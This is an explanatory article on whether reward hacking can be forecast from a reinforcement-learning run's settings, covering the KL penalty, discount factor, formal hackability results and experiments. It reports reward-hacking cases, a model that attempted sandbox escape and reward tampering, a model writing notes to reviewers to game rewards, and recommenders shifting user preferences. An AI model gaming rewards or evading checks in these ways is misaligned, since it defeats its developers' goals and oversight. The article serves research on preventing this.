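# Predicting Reward Hacking from Training Settings Before a Run Starts

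## Reward hacking, training settings and what counts as a prediction

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high score from a training reward without doing what the reward's designers wanted. It occurs in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system receives a numerical reward for each attempt at a task and shifts towards whatever earned more. Researchers have documented reward hacking for years, but they have only partly answered whether anyone can predict it from a training run's settings before the run starts.

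*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing agents. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

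The agent's policy is the rule it used to choose its next move. A policy gives a probability for each available action in each situation. The proxy reward is the game score, the number that training maximizes. The true reward is how well the agent raced, which nobody had written down in a form the training program could use. Circling in the lagoon is an exploit, meaning a specific behaviour that earns proxy reward without earning true reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) expresses the same distinction in symbols. The designers want a high average of R\*(s, a), the true reward for taking action a in situation s, but the training procedure raises the average of a different function, R(s, a), and does not use R\* in its updates.

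Reward hacking differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and worse on new ones by the same measure. The boat agent would presumably have kept scoring well in new races. Because the fault is in the scoring rule, testing a policy on new tasks with the same rule does little to expose an exploit.

Developers usually repair a reward after someone notices a problem. That works when there are few rewards and people have time to check each one. But a company training a large language model uses a great many environments, each consisting of a set of tasks and the program that runs and scores them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and that reward hacks and misconfigurations had "started outpacing our ability to filter or fix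 them". In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for roughly a month and flagged more than 10% of them during the freeze. That figure also includes broken tasks and misconfigurations, so it is not a rate of hackable rewards. Reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms. In a later assessment of four security incidents, Anthropic said that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

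Loopholes that developers miss can affect a model's behavior well beyond the tasks it was trained on. As a test, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments it knew to be hackable. In simulated scenarios, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and was willing to tamper with its own reward function, both to a greater degree than the company's public models. If some loopholes will remain, it would help a great deal to know which runs they will spoil and how soon.

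### How a training run works

A run repeats one cycle many times. When a language model is trained to program, for example, the model is the policy. The training program draws a batch of tasks and has the model attempt each one several times; each attempt is a rollout. A scoring program gives every rollout a number, such as 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its probabilities, to make high-scoring rollouts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and draws the next batch. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reduces the adjustment to a product of two things: the direction in which the weights must move to make an action more probable, and a number for how good the action was.

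GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a popular way of computing that second number. It takes the rollouts for one task, subtracts their mean reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose four attempts at a programming task score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. The successful attempt gets the same weight whether it solved the problem or passed by rewriting the tests, and the update makes the model more likely to do the same thing again.

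If all four rewards are zero or all four are one, they provide no training signal. Lambert notes that many developers therefore restrict training beforehand to tasks that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. The same logic applies to hacks. Training cannot directly reinforce an exploit that no rollout contains, and once every rollout for a task contains the exploit and earns the same reward, that task provides no further training signal.

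### Settings that change the best policy

Before a run starts, its designers set several numbers, including the discount factor, the KL coefficient and the scale of the reward relative to any penalty. These three help determine which policy is best according to the training objective.

The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes the expected value of

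r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value; with γ = 0.99, for about 90%. A change in γ can therefore reverse the order of two policies, one of which earns a little soon and the other a lot later. For language models the setting is usually out of play. Lambert explains that developers normally treat a whole answer as one action with one reward and set γ to 1. Models that work through many steps with tools, such as a web browser or a code interpreter, come closer to the classic situation.

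The KL coefficient, λ, sets the price of drifting away from the starting point. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model as it was before reinforcement learning, the reference policy, and train the new policy to maximize

average proxy reward − λ × KL divergence.

The KL divergence here measures how far the trained policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's. It is the average, over answers the trained policy produces, of the log of the trained policy's probability for the answer minus the log of the reference policy's. It is zero when the two policies agree, and is measured in nats when the logs are natural.

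A toy calculation shows how much λ can affect exploit use. Suppose the reference policy uses an exploit in 1% of its answers, the exploit earns one point more than an honest answer, and all honest answers earn the same reward. A policy that always used the exploit would have a KL divergence of ln(100), or about 4.6 nats, from the reference policy. At λ = 0.1 the penalty for that divergence is 0.46 points, which is less than the one point gained from the exploit. At λ = 1 the penalty is 4.6 points. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the results to add up to one. It uses the exploit in 99.6% of answers at λ = 0.1 and in 2.7% at λ = 1.

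Only the ratio of reward to λ enters that formula, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing λ by ten. With no penalty, rescaling the whole reward doesn't change the order of the policies. In standard GRPO, however, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any uniform rescaling before the update, so the balance between reward and penalty depends on λ and not on the size of the rewards.

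Many recent runs have no KL penalty (λ = 0), so the best policy is whichever one earns the most proxy reward, however far it is from the starting model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the penalty as a guard against reward hacking that some newer work omits, and Lambert lists several reasoning models whose developers removed it. He gives three reasons: their runs were longer, they wanted the model to explore further, and rewards based on checkable answers had become less prone to overoptimization, in which true reward falls as proxy reward rises. Anthropic's trouble with its environments is a reason to be wary of the third.

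### Settings that change what training finds

The remaining settings leave the best policy where it is. They affect which behaviours the run comes across and how quickly it strengthens them.

Exploration is the variety in a policy's attempts. For a language model, it depends largely on how much randomness goes into choosing each word. The number of rollouts per task determines how many chances a rare behaviour has to appear. A model that uses an exploit once in a thousand attempts will usually not use it in a group of 16. The learning rate is the size of each adjustment to the weights, and the number of steps is how many adjustments the run makes. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) varied several of these settings in *SimHack*, a method for forecasting hacking from smaller runs. They used 16 to 64 rollouts per task and learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00007, and they also changed the order of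 the training tasks. They call the combination of starting model, ordered tasks and settings a recipe.

The division between the two groups is useful but not strict. A higher KL coefficient changes the best policy and, as Lambert points out, can also increase the number of training steps needed to reach it. A short run with a small learning rate may stay close to the reference policy even without a KL penalty, because the policy has not had time to move far. An argument about the best policy therefore concerns the result of unlimited, successful training, and real runs stop earlier, sometimes much earlier.

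### What counts as a prediction

"Will this run hack its reward?" bundles together three questions that need different evidence.

One question is whether the objective ranks some hacking policy above the policies the designers want. In the boat example, it did. DeepMind (2020) described the points for hitting blocks along the track as a shaping reward, an extra reward given on the way to a goal to make learning easier, and observed that it had changed the optimal policy to going in circles. This followed from the game and its scoring, so it was true before OpenAI trained anything.

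Another question is whether this run will find the exploit. An agent that never entered the lagoon could not have learned that circling there scored higher than racing. The last question is when the exploit will dominate. Deng and colleagues define hacking onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts are hacks. Repeated runs of one recipe reach that point at different steps because each run samples different rollouts by chance. Deng and colleagues therefore forecast a range of onset steps with probabilities attached, and give a single number only as a summary of that range.

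The evidence also comes in three kinds, and they differ mainly in when they become available.

The easiest information to obtain is the specification, which consists of the reward, the rules of the environment, the discount factor and the KL coefficient. At least in settings small enough to analyse, this can be enough to determine whether an exploit earns more reward than the intended behaviour. In the boat example, someone could in principle have compared the points from a lap of the lagoon with the points from a finished race, but only if they had first thought of circling the lagoon.

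The next inputs to a forecast are samples and pilot runs. Samples from the model before reinforcement learning give the baseline hack rate, which is the share of rollouts that already contain an exploit. Pilot runs, which are smaller or cheaper runs used to help forecast another run, add information about how fast training amplifies that rate. Both require a working detector to recognize and count hacks. Deng and colleagues allow a forecaster to use rollouts from the starting model and the full record of pilot runs in the same environment, but no update, saved copy or partial record from the run being forecast.

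Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through the run, fall outside that boundary. They can be very informative, but they are available only after spending on the run has begun. In February 2026 Anthropic saw its Mythos Preview model writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and padding its answers with caveats to collect a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. Monitoring worked in this instance, but a prediction before the run can draw only on the specification, samples from the starting model and pilot runs.

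### How to score a forecast

Three measures recur in this literature, and a forecast can look excellent on one and poor on another.

Relative error is the gap between the predicted and the observed value, divided by the observed value. If the predicted median onset is step 90 and the observed median is step 100, the relative error is 10%.

Rank correlation measures how well a forecast puts recipes in the right order, regardless of how far off the predicted values are. Deng and colleagues use Spearman's version, which runs from 1 for a perfect match through 0 for no relation to −1 for a complete reversal. Suppose three recipes reach onset at steps 50, 100 and 200, and the forecasts are 100, 200 and 400. Every forecast has a relative error of 100%, yet the rank correlation is 1. These forecasts correctly identify the safest recipe, but they are useless for deciding when to stop a run because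 each predicts onset at twice the actual step. A high rank correlation is also weaker evidence when there are few recipes, since a random ordering of three is exactly right one time in six.

AUC (area under the curve) suits yes-or-no outcomes. It is the chance that a randomly chosen run that hacked got a higher risk score than a randomly chosen run that did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 0.9 means that the score orders nine out of ten such pairs correctly. AUC does not measure when hacking starts, and it is undefined if every run hacked.

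## What the reward functions alone determine

The specification is the easiest evidence to get about a run, and theorists have worked out how much follows from it. They generously assume that a designer knows the environment, the proxy reward and even the true reward exactly. They then ask whether the designer can tell, without training anything, if raising the proxy reward could lower the true reward.

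Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, were the first to treat this question formally. They compare policies by expected return, the average discounted sum of rewards that a policy collects. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise expected proxy return while lowering expected true return. Otherwise they are unhackable on that set, even if some switches raise expected proxy return and leave expected true return unchanged.

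Their example is a household robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, because no change in which rooms are cleaned raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If the proxy also omits the bedroom, the pair becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic then scores 1 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 and 2. In this example, a proxy can safely omit rooms only if their combined value is no more than the value of any single room it includes.

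The robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but most reinforcement learning policies assign probabilities to their actions, and the result is much worse for them.

### Visit counts and a three-action example

A policy's visit count for a state and action is the expected number of times it takes that action in that state, where a visit t steps from the start counts as γᵗ of a visit. At γ = 0.9, a robot that stands still for ever visits its one state 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times. Expected return is then

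the sum, over all states and actions, of reward × visit count.

Return is calculated like a shop bill, with rewards as the prices and visit counts as the quantities. The environment, the discount factor and the policy determine the visit counts, while the reward function determines only the rewards. Return is therefore linear in visit counts, so if one policy's counts lie halfway between those of two others, its return also lies halfway between theirs, whatever the reward function.

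A case with one state, one step and three actions is enough to show why linearity matters. The true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 1, 0 and 0.5. With a single step, the visit counts are just the probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ of the three actions, so

true return = p₁ + 0.5p₂

proxy return = p₁ + 0.5p₃.

Both rewards rank action 1 highest, but they rank the other two in opposite orders. Moving a tenth of the probability from action 2 to action 3 raises the proxy return by 0.05 and lowers the true return by 0.05, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

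The general argument represents the possible policies as points in a triangle with one corner for each action. Because return is linear, policies with equal true return lie on straight, parallel lines, and so do policies with equal proxy return. If the two sets of lines run in different directions, a line from each set passes through every point inside the triangle, and the two lines divide the area around that point into four wedges. In one of these wedges, the proxy return is higher and the true return lower than at the point. This can be avoided only if both returns increase in the same direction, so that the rewards order all policies identically, or if one reward is constant and so has no such lines.

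Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, two rewards are unhackable over all stochastic policies only if they rank the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves this theorem differently, by comparing the directions in which the two returns rise fastest.

The theorem still applies after bad policies are ruled out, because it requires only a set that contains at least one policy together with every policy sufficiently close to it. This includes the set of policies whose return is within some fixed amount of the best, however small that amount, and the set of policies that nearly always take one preferred action. For example, suppose a policy takes action 1 with probability 0.98 and action 2 otherwise. Replacing action 2 with action 3 raises its proxy return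 from 0.98 to 0.99 but lowers its true return from 0.99 to 0.98.

### Finite sets and simplifications

A finite set of policies, such as the set of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, has no volume. For finite sets, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. The proof gradually changes the true reward into one that reverses the order of some policies. Two policies must have equal value before their order can reverse, and the reward function at that point is the required proxy.

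*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original statement, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one straight line. Any set of only two policies violates this condition, and a reward that isn't constant can then only match the true order of the two policies or reverse it.

A proxy is a simplification of the true reward if it gives equal value to some policies that the true reward ranks differently, keeps all the true reward's ties and never reverses its ranking. In the three-action example, a proxy that assigns 1, 0 and 0 to the actions is a simplification if the policy must always take the same action. If the policy can randomize, the same proxy is hackable. A policy that takes action 1 40% of the time and action 3 otherwise scores 0.4 on both rewards, while one that takes action 1 30% of the time and action 2 otherwise scores lower on the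 proxy (0.3) but higher on the true reward (0.65).

Some true rewards have no simplification other than a constant reward, even on a finite set of policies. This can happen when the true reward already contains many ties, because the proxy has to preserve them while adding another. Even when the true reward has no ties, there may be few ways to add one. Skalse and colleagues studied an environment with two states, two actions and therefore four deterministic policies. Reward functions could produce only 12 of the 24 possible strict orderings, and in each of the 12 exactly one pair of policies could be tied. Forcing a third policy into the tie made all four equal.

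These finite results are of little use to someone about to start a run. They show that a safe proxy exists, but not that the chosen proxy is safe, and training normally passes through stochastic policies before reaching any deterministic one. The results are more applicable when a developer is choosing among a few finished models.

### How settings enter

The definition of hackability doesn't include the learning rate, the number of rollouts or the number of steps. These settings matter because they limit which policies a run can reach. Suppose a run can't use action 3, perhaps because a filter blocks it. The remaining policies differ only in how they divide their probability between actions 1 and 2. Their true return is 0.5 + 0.5p₁ and their proxy return is p₁. Both rise with p₁, so the pair is unhackable over these policies.

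If action 1 is the one out of reach, the true return is 0.5p₂ and the proxy return is 0.5p₃. Because p₂ and p₃ add up to one, any gain in proxy return is an equal loss in true return, even though the same two reward functions are harmless in the first case.

Most settings make an action rare but don't block it. If a run keeps p₃ between zero and 0.001, the reachable policies still have volume and the pair is still formally hackable, but a rise in proxy return can then lower true return by at most 0.00075. Because hackability is a yes-or-no property, it poorly describes the effect of settings that work by degrees, such as an early stop or a KL penalty.

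Training on a hackable pair can also end well. Action 1 is best under both rewards, so a run that fully maximizes the proxy ends with the highest possible true return. The true return may still fall during training if action 1 is rare at first and the run makes action 3 more likely sooner. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They also note that the definition counts disagreements over policies that no run would reach. For example, a policy that solved climate change would do badly on a dishwashing reward and very well by its owner's values. That makes the pair hackable, but no robot is likely to discover the policy while learning to wash dishes.

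Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, apply the idea to single updates instead. An update induces reward hacking if it raises the expected proxy return and lowers the expected true return. Such an update is an event in a particular run, so it is much closer to what a forecaster wants to predict. But the reward functions don't determine which updates a run will make.

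### A proxy that correlates until training optimizes it

If nearly every proxy is hackable, calling a proxy hackable doesn't separate reasonable proxies from bad ones. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that designers pick a proxy because it tracks their goal across familiar behaviour. They therefore define a proxy as a reward function that has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for that proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The proxy is hackable if this is true of one of its optimal policies.

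The two definitions can give different results. If the reference policy chooses each of the three actions a third of the time, both rewards average 0.5 and their correlation is also 0.5. The proxy's optimum is action 1, whose true reward is 1, so this proxy is not hackable under the new definition, although the pair is hackable under the old one.

We can add a fourth action, an exploit with a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of 0, that the reference policy takes once in a thousand attempts. The correlation barely changes, from 0.50 to 0.49, but the exploit is now the proxy's optimum, and it earns less true reward than the reference policy. A developer who drew a thousand samples from the reference policy would have a 37% chance of never seeing the exploit.

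Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on true reward. Let G be the trained policy's gain in true return over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of the true reward under the reference policy. Let H be its gain in proxy return, measured the same way with the proxy. Then

G ≥ (1/r) × [H − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

The last term, χ², is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' visit counts, after rescaling each set of counts to add up to one. It equals the average, over the trained policy's visits, of the trained policy's count for each state and action divided by the reference policy's count, minus one. It is zero when the rescaled counts match. If the trained policy spends all its time on one state and action that accounts for one in a thousand of the reference policy's visits, χ² is 999. The bound applies only if the reference policy also visits every state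 and action that the trained policy visits.

The proof standardizes both rewards and subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy reward. The remainder has mean zero and variance 1 − r² under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence limits how far a change in visit counts can shift the mean of any quantity with a known variance. Applying this limit to the remainder and rearranging gives the bound.

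The three-action example shows how cautious the bound is. For a policy that always takes action 1, H is 1.22 and χ² is 2, so the bound is exactly zero, but the actual gain is 1.22. The bound can't be higher because true rewards of 0.5, 0 and 1 would have the same correlation with the proxy, and under those rewards action 1 would be no better than the reference policy's average. For the policy that always uses the exploit, the bound is about −48, while the actual loss is 1.2. A very low bound therefore means that the guarantee is no longer useful, and it doesn't predict the size of the loss.

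### Which terms a designer can know

Running the reference policy before training and scoring its rollouts gives the average and standard deviation of the proxy reward. To estimate the correlation r, someone must also judge the true reward on a sample of the same rollouts. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) say that designers may be able to estimate r only roughly, and that no principled method exists for choosing its value.

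H and χ² depend on the trained policy, which does not exist yet. A designer can still calculate how large the proxy gain H would have to be, at a given divergence χ², for the bound to be positive. With r = 0.5 and χ² = 1, H would have to exceed 0.87. A related inequality in the same paper limits H to the square root of χ², which is 1 here, so only the narrow range of H from 0.87 to 1 would come with a guarantee.

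Sometimes that range is empty. For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy beats the reference policy on both rewards but no policy raises the bound above zero. Liu and colleagues derive the exact worst case over all true rewards with a given correlation. The resulting bound is never weaker than the original, but it still depends on the trained policy's proxy return and divergence.

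### The experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition in five environments:

- In a traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed and the true reward is short commutes.
- In a simulated pandemic, the proxy omits the political cost of some decisions.
- In a simulator of diabetes patients, the proxy favours spending less on insulin and the true reward measures the patient's health.
- For a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, a small reward model serves as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward.
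- In a gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, but a sprinkler square makes every tomato look watered.

In all five cases, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but training on the proxy alone left the true reward well below the reference policy's. In the traffic simulator, the controlled car stopped permanently on the on-ramp, and the cars behind it waited indefinitely. This raised the average speed because highway traffic flowed faster.

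They then penalized the proxy return by subtracting a chosen weight times the square root of χ². The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. The penalty column shows the best weight they tried.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
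| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty turned a large loss into a gain in every environment, though in the pandemic simulator the gain was much smaller than the one from training on the true reward. Basing the penalty on visit counts mattered. When Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalized differences in action probabilities, the policies did not meaningfully improve on the reference policy in the pandemic and glucose simulators. Each slightly smaller dose of insulin looks harmless, but together they lead to dangerous glucose levels. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they can differ for a model that takes many steps with tools.

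In the theory, the recommended setting for the penalty weight is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy, times √(1 − r²). In traffic, glucose and the gridworld, the best weight was 0.2 times that standard deviation, which matches the formula only if the correlation r is about 0.98. In the pandemic simulator, the best weight was 0.02 times the standard deviation, which would require a nearly perfect correlation. Near r = 1, a small error in the correlation changes the recommended weight by a factor of several.

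Errors in the weight can greatly reduce the true reward. In the traffic simulator, doubling the weight from 0.00001 to 0.00002 raised the median true reward from −54.35 thousand to −1.35 thousand, though runs at the higher weight still varied widely. Liu and colleagues point out that the original experiments used the true reward to select the best setting, which a developer normally can't do. They instead chose r by worst-case return, which gave values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

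The penalty uses a second neural network to estimate how the two policies' visit counts differ, and Liu and colleagues also found that the original method trained this network too little. Some of the resulting policies still visited states and actions that the reference policy never reached, where the bound does not apply.

### Using the definitions as predictors

The definition that Skalse and colleagues propose gives the same answer for almost every proxy, so it is of little use as a test before training, even if the theorem behind it is sound. A score that is the same for every run has an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

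The correlation-based definition does distinguish between proxies, but applying it requires the proxy's optimal policy and that policy's true reward. A designer can calculate both in a small environment, but in a large one the purpose of the run is to find the optimal policy, so the designer doesn't have it beforehand. Neither definition refers to training steps, so neither can be used to predict when hacking will begin.

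The five experiments don't measure predictive accuracy either. Laidlaw and colleagues chose environments already known for reward hacking and, except in the language-model case, tuned the training settings so that hacking would occur when no penalty was applied. None of the environments had a correlated proxy that turned out to be safe, so the results can't show how often the definition would separate safe runs from unsafe ones.

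Both definitions also need the true reward, which can be hard to supply even in research. In the language-model experiment, the "true" reward was itself a learned reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train a policy on it because they found that a policy could hack it too, given enough optimization.

Human judgments can fill part of the gap. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) proposes collecting people's preferences between attempts by a policy trained on the proxy and attempts by a reference policy, then using them to learn a correction to the proxy. The correction concentrates on behaviour that the proxy scored too highly. Nobody has to write down the true reward, but the method needs a policy already trained on the proxy, so a developer who wanted the answer before the main run would have to do a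 pilot run first.

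## How the discount factor can make a loop beat the goal

The definitions above take the discount factor, γ, as given. In a small problem, we can work out with a few lines of arithmetic how changing γ affects which policy earns the most.

### Loop or finish

Suppose an agent can do one of two things. It can go round a loop that pays 1 point on every step for ever, much as the boat-racing agent circled its lagoon. Or it can head for the goal, which pays nothing along the way, pays 50 points ten steps from now and then ends the episode. The designers want it to finish. Looping is worth

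1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

and finishing is worth 50γ¹⁰.

| γ | Value of looping | Value of finishing | Better for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.05 | Loop |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 5.4 | Finish |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 17.4 | Finish |
| 0.97 | 33.3 | 36.9 | Finish |
| 0.99 | 100.0 | 45.2 | Loop |

The two values are equal when 50γ¹⁰(1 − γ) = 1, at γ ≈ 0.791 and γ ≈ 0.974. Finishing is worth more between those points, and looping is worth more outside them. At low γ, the goal is too far away to count for much. At high γ, the loop's small rewards add up to more than the discounted goal, and their total keeps growing as γ approaches 1, whereas the goal is never worth more than 50. A common default, 0.99, is in the range where looping is worth more. Looping for a while and then finishing is never better than the better of the two plans, because its value is a weighted average of theirs.

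If the loop gives a reward of c per step and the goal gives G after n steps, finishing is the better policy only when Gγⁿ(1 − γ) is greater than c. The left side is largest at γ = n/(n + 1), or about 0.91 here. If the goal were worth 28 points instead of 50, the loop would be the better policy for every value of γ.

This two-sided pattern can also occur without an endless loop. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a fork whose left branch gives a reward of 10 at once and whose right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range, the 50 is discounted too heavily, and above it, the loss that follows cancels most of the gain.

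This calculation requires no training, but someone must have thought of the loop and know its reward per step. The result is also sensitive to that reward. If the loop gave half a point per step, finishing would beat looping for any γ between about 0.715 and 0.989, but at 2 points per step, finishing would not beat looping at any γ.

A computer can also search for the exploit if the environment's rules are fully known and its states are few enough to list. Value iteration, which calculates the best policy by working backwards from future rewards, state by state, will then find even a loop that nobody suspected. A person still has to compare the resulting policy with the intended one.

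### Rewards tuned to one setting

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) used value iteration this way in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, on rewards written by 30 people with reinforcement learning experience. The environment was a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task was to be not hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It was hungry unless it had eaten on the previous step, could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Each participant had an hour to choose those numbers, a learning algorithm and the algorithm's settings.

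For each submission, Booth and colleagues computed the best policy under the participant's reward and discount factor, then checked whether it kept the agent fed as well as the best policy under the true reward did. Of the 30 submissions, 25 passed when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners.

Some of the failures were loops. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and negative rewards for the two thirsty states. The best policy was to stand at the water and drink indefinitely, collecting 0.3 a step. Another participant's reward, which gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, worked when the food was near and failed when it was far away. In the formula above, moving the food farther away raises n and changes nothing else. The same participant said during the session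 that a positive reward for the hungry but not thirsty state "is not the way to go".

Most participants (83%) had chosen the reward values by ranking how good each state was. Only 30% mentioned that the agent would add up rewards over time. A ranking of states doesn't include the information needed to calculate whether the agent earns more by looping or by finishing.

Booth and colleagues also trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for this task at γ = 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5, and ranked the functions at each γ by how long the agents stayed fed during training. Kendall's rank correlation, which uses the same scale as Spearman's, was 0.07 between the rankings at γ = 0.99 and 0.8, 0.04 between 0.99 and 0.5, and 0.12 between 0.8 and 0.5. With one reward function, agents stayed fed for an average of about 94,000 of the 400,000 training steps at γ = 0.8 and about 13,000 at γ = 0.99.

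Much of this reshuffling must come from how quickly an agent learns from a given reward, rather than from changes in the best policy. When Booth and colleagues instead changed the learning rate, which doesn't affect which policy is best, the correlation was just as low, at 0.11. Switching between learning algorithms on a smaller set of 107 rewards gave correlations from −0.08 to 0.25.

The participants had the same problem. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layout, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. Practitioners usually tune a reward by trial and error with the other settings fixed, so good behavior in earlier runs is weak evidence that the reward will still work after γ changes. Changing γ also means repeating the value-iteration check, because γ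 is one of its inputs.

### When the system can change what people want

In the loop example, the designers want the same thing whatever the agent does. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider systems that can change what the person who supplies the reward wants. For example, a recommender system may learn from clicks, and each click reflects what the user wants at that moment, which earlier recommendations may have shaped.

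Their main example is a user called Bob, whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. The first such recommendation earns −100, because Bob dislikes it. It also changes his preferences, so he rates every later one at +100. Over H steps the total is

−100 + 100(H − 1),

which is zero for two steps and positive from the third onwards. Under a discount factor, and if doing nothing earns zero, the same numbers make influence worthwhile once γ exceeds 0.5.

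Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for environments in which the user has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the original set. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step after changing the user than it ever could without doing so, then every optimal policy changes the user when the horizon is long enough. The system gives up reward once to change the user but gains on every step afterward, just as it does with the loop at high γ.

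A short horizon removes some incentives to influence users. If a form of influence takes N steps, a system trained over fewer than N steps can't carry it out during training, and even a plan that fits within the horizon may not have time to earn back the reward it gives up early on. But a short horizon also makes the system ignore later losses. Clickbait earns more reward on the current step but lowers the user's trust in all later recommendations. A system that looks one step ahead always chooses it, while one that looks further ahead avoids it because of the lost trust. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence users.

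These are constructed examples and a theorem about a simple class of environments, so they don't indicate how often deployed recommenders change people's preferences. They also reveal a gap in any check that compares a proxy with the true reward. Under Bob's original preferences, the system should never show him conspiracy content, but under his later ones, it always should. Someone has to decide which preferences define the true reward before comparing the proxy with it.

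### Inaccurate models and inaccurate rewards

A well-known argument for short horizons does not involve faulty rewards. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied agents that plan with a model of their environment, which predicts what each action will lead to. Planning with a lower γ than the one used to measure success can only make the plan worse if the model is exact, but it can give a better policy if the agent has estimated the model from limited data.

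Prediction errors compound. A model that is right 99% of the time at each step has a 90% chance of being right for ten steps in a row, but only a 37% chance for a hundred. A planner with γ = 0.99 gives a lot of weight to distant steps, where the model is least reliable. Lowering γ to 0.9 cuts the total weight on all rewards from 100 to 10, but the planner then largely ignores distant consequences that are real as well as those the model predicts wrongly. The best value of γ therefore depends on how much data the planner has.

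Jiang and colleagues make this precise by treating γ as a control on complexity, like a limit on the number of terms in a curve that keeps it from fitting noise. Assuming the rewards are known, they count the policies that would be optimal under some model of the environment. At γ = 0 the best action in each state depends only on its immediate reward, so there is one such policy whatever the model, apart from ties. The count never falls as γ rises. A larger count makes it more likely that some policy looks best only because of errors in the model. They use this to derive a bound on the loss from planning with the estimated model.

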